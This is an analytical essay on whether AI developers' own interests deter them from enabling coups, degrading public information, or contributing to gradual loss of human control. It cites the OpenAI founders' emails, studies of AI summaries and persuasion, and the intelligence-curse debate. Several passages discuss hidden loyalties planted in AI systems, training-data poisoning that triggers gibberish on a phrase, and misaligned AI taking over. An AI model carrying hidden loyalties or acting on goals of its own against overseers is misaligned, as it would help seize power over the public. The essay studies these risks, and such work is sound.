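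In the later essay, Amodei warns of a "surprise seizure of power" and notes that some companies have captured a state or come to behave like one, citing the East India Company and big American businesses of the late nineteenth century. He now doubts that it is safe to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, and would ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States. For AI companies, he recommends regulation and more separation of power than private firms usually have. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

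His proposed safety tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. They would not cover a seizure of power by a company's own leaders. A test for loss of control might reveal a hidden loyalty by accident, but an auditor looking for one would be more likely to find it.

Quartz reads the January essay partly as "a positioning statement", because Amodei presents Anthropic as the responsible company in a race that he is helping to lead. The ranking does suit him. If the Chinese government is the worst candidate, an American company has a reason to stay ahead, and Amodei argues that an authoritarian country must not be the first to get AI that improves itself. But he gains nothing obvious by telling the public to be suspicious of AI companies. The essay is good evidence that at least one developer recognises the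 danger, though it can't show how he would behave given the chance to take power.

### Fear of a rival at OpenAI

Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and on OpenAI's blog mostly support Shulman's claim that Musk helped to found OpenAI because he feared Google's leaders. However, the clearest evidence dates from after the company's founding in December 2015.

Altman told Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, in a message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If so, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman wanted to keep a rival from winning, but he didn't say why in that sentence. He might have feared Google's power, its approach to safety, or both.

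Musk was more explicit in a 2016 message quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 and which Demis Hassabis led, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be very bad because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were also afraid of one another. They were negotiating over a new for-profit structure, which Musk wanted to control. On 20 September, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the negotiation was the highest-stakes conversation he and co-founder Greg Brockman had ever taken part in. In a passage that Futurism quotes, he wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear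 that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it would be a bad idea to give Musk the means to become a dictator himself. Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, had heard the same demand when she met the two men. She emailed Musk that they seemed to insist on an "ironclad agreement to not have any person have absolute control of AGI", PC Gamer reports. Musk called the September message "the final straw" and told them to leave or to continue as a non-profit, according to Transformer. The quarrel later reached the courts. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traced it to a rivalry over who should run OpenAI and prevent an AI "dictatorship".

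The 2017 emails may overstate the fear, because people bargaining over control have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous the other side would be. They also record other people's views of Hassabis, and don't show that he wanted such power. But the founders wrote these messages privately, years before the lawsuit, and expressed the same worry in several of them. Fear of a rival's power was probably one of their main motives, alongside ambition, scientific interest and concern about safety.

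They all kept building AI despite that fear. They founded OpenAI to compete with Google. Musk left its board in 2018 and started another rival, xAI, in 2023. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

### Who would be on the winning side

Suppose that someone did seize power with the help of a frontier AI company. "The developers" would probably not win as a group.

The head of an AI company is best placed to use hidden loyalties or exclusive access to seize power, and would gain the most from success. But the company has no army and, as Amodei says, lacks a state's legitimacy. Its head would have to hide the plan from colleagues, auditors and intelligence agencies until the AI systems were strong enough to prevent an arrest, and could face life in prison if the plan failed.

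Other insiders have much less to gain. An engineer who helps install a hidden loyalty becomes a witness whom the new ruler may not trust. Staff who know nothing about the plan would lose their rights along with everyone else. Investors might get nothing even from a very profitable dictatorship, because a ruler who controls the courts can stop paying dividends.

A head of state starts with an army, a police force and a legal right to give orders, and may need the company only to supply and run the systems. That need gives the company's leaders some bargaining power at first. But AI that can replace soldiers can probably replace engineers too. Once the systems can maintain and improve themselves, the ruler no longer needs the people who built them, and those people have no independent court in which to enforce a promise.

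The state is different from the person who leads it. Ministries, courts and parliament might lose their power to a president who used AI to bypass them. These institutions might also nationalise or break up a company that seemed too powerful. The founder would then lose a lot of wealth and influence, but probably not life or freedom, and the intervention might prevent a coup.

In any of these cases, the AI could turn out to be the winner. A person who replaces human supporters with AI has to trust it completely, because too few loyal people remain to control it. If the systems have goals of their own, the plotter has given them an army. The plotter is then as exposed as everyone else, and the shared-fate argument applies again, but only to someone who takes that danger seriously.

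Business owners have mistakenly trusted a ruler before. Fritz Thyssen, heir to one of Germany's largest steel fortunes, gave money to the Nazi party and helped Hitler meet other industrialists. He later turned against the regime and fled to Switzerland when war broke out in 1939, and the state confiscated his property. He was arrested in France in 1940 and spent most of the war in captivity, partly in concentration camps.

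Boris Berezovsky, a Russian businessman, used his influence over the country's main television channel to help Vladimir Putin's allies in the 1999 elections. The two men fell out within months of Putin becoming president, and Berezovsky left Russia in 2000. Britain granted him asylum in 2003. It is less clear how much property the state took from him, since a London judge in 2012 rejected his claims that threats had forced him to sell his assets and called him an unreliable witness.

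Thyssen and Berezovsky are famous partly because they lost, and both had quarrelled with their rulers. Friedrich Flick, another German steel magnate, cooperated with the Nazis and grew much richer under them. Roman Abramovich, Berezovsky's former partner, stayed on good terms with the Kremlin and kept a large fortune. So a business owner who backs a dictator may do very well, but has to stay loyal and keeps the property only as long as the dictator allows it.

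AI developers might be in more danger than most business owners, because they would control something a ruler needed to stay in power. The aircraft maker Hugo Junkers had not supported the Nazis, and they wanted his factories for rearmament. In 1933 they forced him to hand over his patents and most of his company. A ruler who depended on AI for the army and police would have an even stronger reason to take it from an independent-minded founder.

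### Governments and AI companies in 2026

The American government showed in February 2026 how much pressure it could put on an AI company. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

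Although the dispute was only about a contract, it tested several objections to the coup argument. Anthropic refused a powerful customer, but its refusal achieved less than it might have because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said that its contract had similar limits. Anthropic also went to court, and a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action in March, but an appeals court in Washington let a related measure stand in April.

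By the autumn the two sides were cooperating more publicly. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump described the voluntary accord as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

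The accord might offer some protection against a company's own leaders, because an independent auditor with full access to the company's training records could make hidden loyalties harder to install. It seems to offer much less protection against a president. Its reported terms restrict companies but not the government's use of their systems, and Clayton answers to the president. Because the state can ignore the accord, it would do little to reassure a founder worried about losing the company to the state.

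### Whether the chance of losing deters

The effect depends on whether developers think they would lose by trying to take power or by holding back.

Suppose an attempt to seize power has a 20% chance of success, and the developer values success at 100 and failure at −50. The attempt's expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, so the risk of failure will deter a developer who can safely do nothing.

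Suppose that if this developer holds back, a rival has a 50% chance of seizing power, in which case the developer would also lose 50. Holding back then loses 25 on average, which is worse than trying. The developer therefore tries, even though its attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. It would do so whenever the rival's chance was above 40%. As in Shulman's account of the race, a danger that exists anyway is no longer a reason to hold back.

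The risk of betrayal, by contrast, makes the attempt less attractive. If the developer needs a ruler's help, the ruler might afterwards take everything and leave the developer 50 worse off. With the rival's chance still at 50%, a risk of betrayal above about one in six would make the developer hold back. A developer who knew what happened to Thyssen might well estimate a higher risk.

Developers have to decide whether to build stronger AI before someone else does, and few are likely to be thinking about a coup. Building it is legal and profitable, and those who come second don't go to prison. The penalty for failure, which is the main deterrent in the example, is therefore small, while the fear of living under a rival's control remains. The OpenAI emails show founders with this fear choosing to compete.

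The chance of losing probably deters open conspiracies with a head of state, especially among staff and investors, who would gain little from them. It mostly gives the heads of companies more reason to be first, and whoever is first has the exclusive access to the strongest systems that a seizure of power would require. To fear losing less, they would need some assurance that no rival could seize power either. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that companies share their strongest systems with several independent parties, but this would help only if each company could check that the others were doing it too.

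## Damage to public information that pays AI companies

AI companies could damage what the public knows just by selling tools that people want, even if nobody plans to deceive the public, as someone who wants to seize a country might. The damage would make it harder for people to tell what is true, whom to trust, and what other people believe.

An incident from before chatbots illustrates the third form. In 2017 American regulators asked the public to comment on rules for internet providers and received more than 22 million replies. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student had used a simple program to submit another 7.7 million. A language model could now word each comment differently, which would make the fakes harder to spot.

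### Why nobody gets the bill

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, named reduced trust in online sources as a harm that could be "complex and diffuse" and hard to attribute to any one company. They expected AI companies to invest too little in preventing such externalities, and pointed out that future generations can't penalise the companies.

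Suppose misleading AI content costs each of 100 million people $50 a year in wasted time and bad purchases, or $5 billion in total. Ten companies supply the tools that produce it and split $1 billion in annual revenue equally. If a fifth of that is profit, a founder who owns 10% of one company gains $2 million a year. Even if misleading content cost the founder a thousand times as much as an ordinary reader, the founder would lose only $50,000. No reader would sue over $50, and few could find out which company's tool had written what they read.

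*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) treats a society's capacity to check what AI produces as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help maintain it. In this model, each person has some ability to reason and check facts unaided, which grows with practice and fades without it. If *K* is the total of these abilities, society's capacity to catch errors is *K*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. People who hand a task to AI consider the loss of their own skill, but not how that loss weakens society's capacity to catch errors. They therefore use AI more than is best for society as a whole.

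The early losses can look harmless. With α = 0.5, losing the first half of *K* removes 29% of society's checking capacity, and losing the second half removes the other 71%. Meng also assumes that people judge the risk of AI failure by how often they have seen one. A long period without visible failures then leads them to rely on AI more while they become less able to cope without it. The paper is preliminary and purely theoretical, so it explains how such a decline could happen but provides no evidence that one has begun.

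### Machine-made content on platforms

AI already writes a large share of the text on some websites. Zhen Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an AI-text detector on posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share flagged as AI-written rose from about 2% to 37% on the blogging site Medium and from about 2% to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. Hardly anyone was posting AI text in January 2022, so the starting figures show roughly how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing at that time.

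Companies that sell writing tools earn subscription revenue from AI-written posts, and platforms earn advertising revenue when people read them. Neither publishes how much of its income comes from these posts. The share of text written by AI doesn't measure harm, because a correct answer on Quora is useful whoever wrote it.

Research on false news gives some reason for calm. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it made up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no measurable link between seeing posts from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign and changes in people's attitudes or votes, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were exaggerated, because false stories were already plentiful and few people wanted them. If low demand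 is what limits the spread of false stories, making them cheaper to produce won't change much.

These findings concern beliefs and votes more than trust, and they mostly date from before AI text became common. Even if people rarely believe fakes, they might start to doubt real evidence. Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed true reports of a scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was text, but not when it was video. Realistic AI video might make the tactic work against video too, though nobody has shown this.

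### AI summaries and the websites behind them

In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary search results of American users. The summaries draw on other people's websites, but a reader satisfied with a summary has no need to visit those sites.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect with a randomised experiment. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension that hid the summaries from some of them without leaving a gap on the page. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people who couldn't. Google produced summaries for about 42% of searches, so websites lost roughly one visit for every ten searches overall.

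People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that the remaining visits to websites were neither longer nor more engaged than before, which contradicts Google's claim that summaries send websites better visitors. Links inside the summaries brought little traffic. In a month of browsing by 900 American adults, people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to a page with a summary, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

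Wikipedia lost much less. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly did not yet have Google's AI summaries. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect of seeing a summary is probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. But something else that affected only English readers in 2024 could also have contributed to the drop.

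Publishers also reported losses in an industry survey described in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). The median premium publisher had 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Publishers have an interest in reporting such losses, but the experiment makes their reports believable.

It is less clear how much Google gained. Its advertising revenue kept growing, and it now sells advertisements inside the summaries. But Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on advertisements, so they have no evidence that a summary earns Google more per search. The summaries may help Google more by keeping people from switching to a rival's chatbot.

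The loss of visits is well established, but it harms publishers first. The public loses only if publishers respond by producing less or worse information. One early sign comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people used ChatGPT less. Programmers may have got their answers faster, but nobody else can read or correct a private chat. By contrast, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which commenting on Reddit rose after Google's summaries arrived, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit.

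### Scam advertising

The best figures on who profits from deception come from internal documents at Meta, which trains frontier AI models and owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters investigated the documents, and its reporting appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion of the most obviously fraudulent advertisements a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

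Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but did not provide one. The total also covers illegal gambling and banned medical products, so only part of it came from deceiving people. Meta also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. Even if certain, a fine of that size would not deter a selfish company that earned $7 billion a year from the advertisements. According to one document, the leadership had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, which Meta denies. According to another, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was told not to cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. Meta says this was not a hard limit.

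Meta reduced the harm when it tried, so ignorance was not the main problem. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of banned advertisements in Meta's Chinese revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share was back up to about 16% by mid-2025. Meta says it always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams. Because Meta already had detailed estimates of the harm, Barnett's remedy of better information would have done little here.

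Most of this fraud doesn't depend on AI, and nobody has published how much AI adds to it. But AI makes some steps easier. Consultants hired by Meta found that dishonest advertisers used AI to forge identity documents. When Horwitz placed test advertisements promising returns of 10% a week, Meta's system offered to improve them with AI.

### Persuasion

AI can now change people's minds better than skilled humans can, at least in typed conversations with strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a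 chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Personal data may matter less than many people fear, since *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to a reader's personality makes AI more persuasive.

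In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p, compared with an unrelated chat.

The AI's effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and by then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The extra generosity had disappeared after four and a half months. Participants were also paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that long. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that.

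Companies that sell access to the models earn money when campaigns use them, though no one has published how much. Hackenburg and colleagues see a second benefit for developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. Developers would keep that influence even if every campaign could buy the same model, and it would also help anyone trying to take power. But persuasive models can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months.

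### Whether the damage reaches developers

AI companies train their models partly on text from the web, so filling the web with AI output could hurt them too. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained small language models, each on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided this collapse by keeping the original data and adding AI text to it.

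Developers can do the same, since they have archives from before 2022. They can also filter what they collect and pay for good text. Models have kept improving quickly while AI text has spread, so the pollution has done developers little harm so far. Deliberate pollution may be harder to handle. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents planted in training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. About the same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

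A chatbot that answers questions about current events depends on new reporting, so its owner has a selfish reason to keep publishers in business. Agarwal and Sen note that AI answers could get worse if good publishers withheld their work. But if one company sent publishers more readers, its rivals would also benefit, so each company has a reason to leave that to the others. An exclusive licence to the text would avoid this problem, but it would also keep the text from everyone else's models.

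Loss of trust has not been much of a deterrent either. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Customers can't punish inaccuracy they don't notice, and participants in the persuasion experiments noticed very little. A supplier would suffer more from a mistake customers could trace to it, such as a false claim in a company's legal filing.

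Regulators could make developers pay directly. Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's summaries. Stronach reports in *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* that Google plans to test such controls in Britain before offering them worldwide. But a publisher that opts out would still compete with summaries based on other people's work, so it might not get its readers back. The rule would protect publishers' control over their work better than their income, and would cost Google little.

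### Private access to better information

Developers also need sound information in their own lives, and they can buy some of it. An executive can afford research staff, private doctors and a Bloomberg terminal, which supplies financial news and data for roughly $30,000 a year. The owner of a large platform can also see what millions of people are reading, which helps the owner judge what others believe.

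Science is harder to buy privately. A founder can hire an excellent cancer specialist, but the specialist learns from the same journals as everyone else. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers, many of them linked to businesses that sell fake research. If AI makes such papers cheaper to produce and harder to detect, the founder's doctor will work with worse evidence. Money also can't protect a founder from other people's mistakes, such as electing a reckless government because they believe something false.

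People with access to the best AI may also become worse at checking it. In Meng's model, skilled people get more out of AI, so they hand over more of their thinking and lose their advantage over less skilled people. A narrowing gap is a safer prediction than Meng's claim that skilled people could end up permanently behind, which doesn't seem to follow from the equations. In the model, people delegate more when they are more skilled, so once the skilled had fallen behind, they would delegate less than the others and start to catch up. If Meng is right that the gap narrows, developers' private advantage could shrink, since they are among the heaviest users of AI.

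Developers have a weak selfish reason to protect public information, because their losses come late and, like losses from falling demand, depend too little on any one company's actions.

### When the damage would be a catastrophe

False beliefs would cause a catastrophe if they severely harmed a very large number of people and the institutions that normally correct mistakes could no longer do so in time. Confusion alone isn't a catastrophe, even if it affects billions of people. Nothing measured so far comes close to one. Scams ruin some victims, but courts, scientists and reporters can still expose the fraud.

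The Covid-19 pandemic suggests the possible scale. The American health research organisation KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 deaths in the United States between June 2021 and March 2022. False information caused only some of these deaths. In an experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, false information lowered the share of people who would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States. But Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 that posts Facebook's fact-checkers marked as false did far less to discourage vaccination than accurate but misleading stories, mainly because many more people saw the misleading ones. Removing false AI content would not have prevented most of that harm.

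If AI had weakened public trust enough to double such a toll, the damage would count as a catastrophe. With a deadlier virus, the same distrust would kill more people. Developers would then be at risk too, because people who refused vaccines or ignored warnings could infect them. But the developers would have received the money years earlier, and halting sales during an outbreak would not restore public trust in time.

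## Slow loss of human control and when it reaches developers

People lose influence over their government when they can't tell what is true, and they lose bargaining power when they have no paid work. If such losses continued in every part of society, humans might end up with little influence over anything, even without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment in their 2025 paper of the same name. Developers could profit from it for years before it harmed them.

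### Why institutions might stop serving people

Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought, so they can't ignore what humans want for long. AI could remove that dependence, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

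A firm that treats its workers badly loses them to other firms. If AI does the work, that pressure disappears. Wages also fall, so workers have less to spend. Because their spending guides what firms produce, more of the economy might then go into things like chips and power stations.

In culture, ideas spread through people, so a belief that makes its followers unable to work or raise children tends to die out with them. If AI systems write most of what people read and pass ideas to one another, a belief can harm humans and still spread.

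A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that neglects its people weakens itself. Neglect would do much less harm to a government that had AI officials, AI soldiers and taxes from AI companies. Elections might continue, but voters would have little power to enforce the result if the government ignored it.

People can usually use their power in one system, whether the economy, culture or government, to fix problems in another. Voters can tax a company, and customers can boycott it. This works less well if people's power in all three shrinks together. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that speed up automation, AI-written media can make those rules seem normal, and a government that depends on AI revenue has a reason to adopt them. A firm or country that kept people in charge for their own sake might fall behind its competitors.

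David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that if state payments were citizens' only income, they could get ahead only by pressing for bigger payments, so many might become something like full-time activists. He also suggested that supporting a "legacy human" might come to look irresponsible, because the same resources could run perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. The second prediction is much more speculative than the first.

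### The comparison with oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource and gets little from taxing its people's work. Its government has no financial reason to build good schools, because educating citizens doesn't increase its oil income. Drago and Laine expect AI to make governments and companies even less dependent on their people than oil does, since oil still takes some workers to extract and eventually runs out. They call AI companies "the new rentiers" because anyone who wants to replace workers with AI will have to pay these companies.

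Not all oil states neglect their people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, explain the difference by arguing that a ruler who faces a credible threat of revolt provides public services to win support.

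Norway did even better. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Other countries that were already fairly democratic also avoided the loss of democracy that usually followed an oil discovery.

Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that surveillance and armed drones could protect a ruler from the kind of revolt that Oman's sultan had to fear. Their point about revolt is stronger. Most frontier AI companies are American, and the United States, like Norway, was a democracy long before the new income arrived. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so Norway still depends heavily on workers, while a country whose AI did nearly all the work would not.

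The history of oil should also worry AI investors. Between 1973 and 1980, Saudi Arabia took over the oil company Aramco in stages from the American firms that owned it. It paid them, but they lost control of the business. A state that lived on AI income would have a similar reason to own the companies that produced it.

### Would the people at the top lose influence too?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that a slow loss of control would reach developers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that most people could lose their influence once nobody needs their work. But some people would still own the companies and data centres, and AI could invest their money for them. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control unless the AI were misaligned. Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and a few dozen people could agree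 to stop. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment is a catastrophe that would enrich the heads of AI companies, and they have no selfish reason to prevent it.

One of the paper's authors replied to him that the person nominally in charge of a big institution is often more its servant than its master. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from medieval customs collectors. The king once had much say over the duties they collected and could spend the money, but in practice he now has neither power. AI systems in a ministry might similarly serve the ministry while the minister signs what they write.

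A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings gave up power peacefully. On this reading, the comparison suggests something closer to a violent AI takeover, which developers would have more reason to fear.

Leaders might also give up control knowingly. Another author imagined someone accepting a deal to be "rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which their AI does as it pleases. Every leader who takes such a deal puts pressure on the others, who can't have power later unless they have it now. Davidson asked why this leader wouldn't instead hand control to an AI that represented their interests. The author expected such an AI to be much less competitive, so leaders might not choose it even if they knew how to build it.

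Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the paper's story himself. In it, about 20 frontier AI companies and several rival blocs use AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Hundreds of senior people would have to cooperate to stop the process. They would lose a far better use of the future, but they wouldn't die, so they have little selfish reason to cooperate. He found the story coherent but thought it unlikely.

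The two sides disagree about whether the harm ever reaches the people who run AI companies, but neither expects it to reach them soon. Other owners may be less safe, because property depends on a state to enforce it, and an investor with no wages to fall back on would lose everything if the state stopped.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could slow the process, such as people organising against AI. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take over might start a serious conflict long before it could.

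Jedlička's objection seems right about the next few years, when employers and armies will still need people and a strike can still hurt. It is less convincing about a later period when employers and armies no longer need people. The objection also matters for developers' exposure, because they could lose money or be put in danger within a few years if a backlash came early. That might restrain them more than a distant loss of power.

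### A possible order of losses

If people have influence because others need them, they should lose it in roughly the order in which AI can replace them. The order in this table is a reasoned conjecture.

| Group, from first to last | Why it has influence now | How it might lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employers need their labour | AI does the work more cheaply |
| Ordinary voters | The state needs their taxes and cooperation | The state lives on AI income and uses AI officials |
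| Smaller firms and states | Others need what they produce | A few AI suppliers set the terms |
| Staff of AI companies | Few other people can build the models | AI does the research |
| Boards and investors of AI companies | They can replace the managers | They can't follow what the company does, or the state stops protecting their rights |
| Leaders of AI companies | They make the final decisions | They approve whatever the AI recommends |

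Only the top of the table has much evidence behind it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine predict "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring beginners and then lay off increasingly senior people. The weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI fits this prediction, though remote work may explain part of it. Voters come later in the table than workers because a vote stays legally valid when a job disappears.

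AI company staff are in the least certain position. They are well paid and hard to replace today, but their employers have the best AI and strong reasons to use it for research. Staff could lose influence at work before voters lose any influence over the state.

### Could company leaders lose control first?

The same reasoning could put the heads of AI companies near the top of the table. They can use the strongest systems before anyone else, so they may hand important decisions to those systems while most governments still rely on human officials.

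AI companies already delegate a lot of work to AI. In an August 2025 survey, published that year as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude for about 60% of their work, although more than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it. Delegation has increased since then, and by 2026, as Amodei wrote, AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies.

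Writing the code is different from deciding what to build. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that its leaders could still override the schedule when they wanted to. But leaders can only step in once someone has noticed a problem, and OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare intrusion.

A shortage of human attention could make this worse. Suppose AI systems make 2,000 changes a day to a company's code and experiments, and staff can check 1,000 of them properly. If the number of changes doubles every six months and staff can still check only 1,000 a day, they will be checking about 3% after two years. They could have other AI systems check the rest, but the leaders would then depend on AI to judge whether AI was reliable.

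The heads of AI companies could therefore lose practical control of their companies quite early, perhaps before most voters noticed any change, while keeping their titles and shares. Losing control would strengthen the shared-fate argument only if they felt it as a loss, and a chief executive who gets richer by approving the AI's recommendations may not.

### Why a late loss deters so little

People usually give a future loss less weight than the same loss today. If *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the loss, the weight is 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*. A loss fifteen years away has a weight of 0.48 at a discount rate of 5% and 0.065 at 20%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how AI developers discount their own loss of control.

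At the 5% rate, a fifteen-year delay cuts the exposed developer's *L* from 200 to 96, which is just low enough for the developer to take the risky step in the worked example. At 20%, it cuts *L* to 13.

The gains come much sooner. If the same developer receives an *E* of 20 almost at once, that gain is larger than the loss discounted at the 20% rate plus the 1 it would have earned had everything gone well. By its own reckoning, the developer therefore does better in this catastrophe than in the good outcome, even though it eventually loses everything.

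A developer can change its mind as the loss gets closer. Suppose it faces the same choice every year, with no early gain. At a 5% discount rate, it stops after one year, when the loss is 14 years away. At 20%, it stops only when the loss is less than four years away, a little after year 11. If people can reverse the process only during the first eight years, the developer with the 20% rate stops about three years too late.

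Davidson thinks a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. He is probably right that people would understand it better over time. But the groups that suffer first would be losing their power to respond, while company leaders, who would keep that power longest, would still be doing well.

No single step causes the harm. In Katja Grace's article for AI Impacts, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes the AI lawyer has bad motives of its own, and that moving resources to such systems is slowly disempowering humanity. The client cares about that, but hiring the AI for one case adds very little to the problem, and refusing would cost $9,900.

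Suppose ten million choices like this one would together end human control, and each client would pay $1 million to keep it. A client who hires the AI lawyer then loses only 10 cents' worth of control through their own choice. A selfish client would refuse the AI lawyer only if they valued human control at $99 billion or more. But if all ten million clients hire it, each saves $9,900 and loses human control, which was worth $1 million to them.

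Companies can face the same choice. Grace also imagines an AI system that mines coal very aggressively. It may suit a coal company's owners for years, and harm them and everyone else only once it has enough resources and control to mine on a destructive scale.

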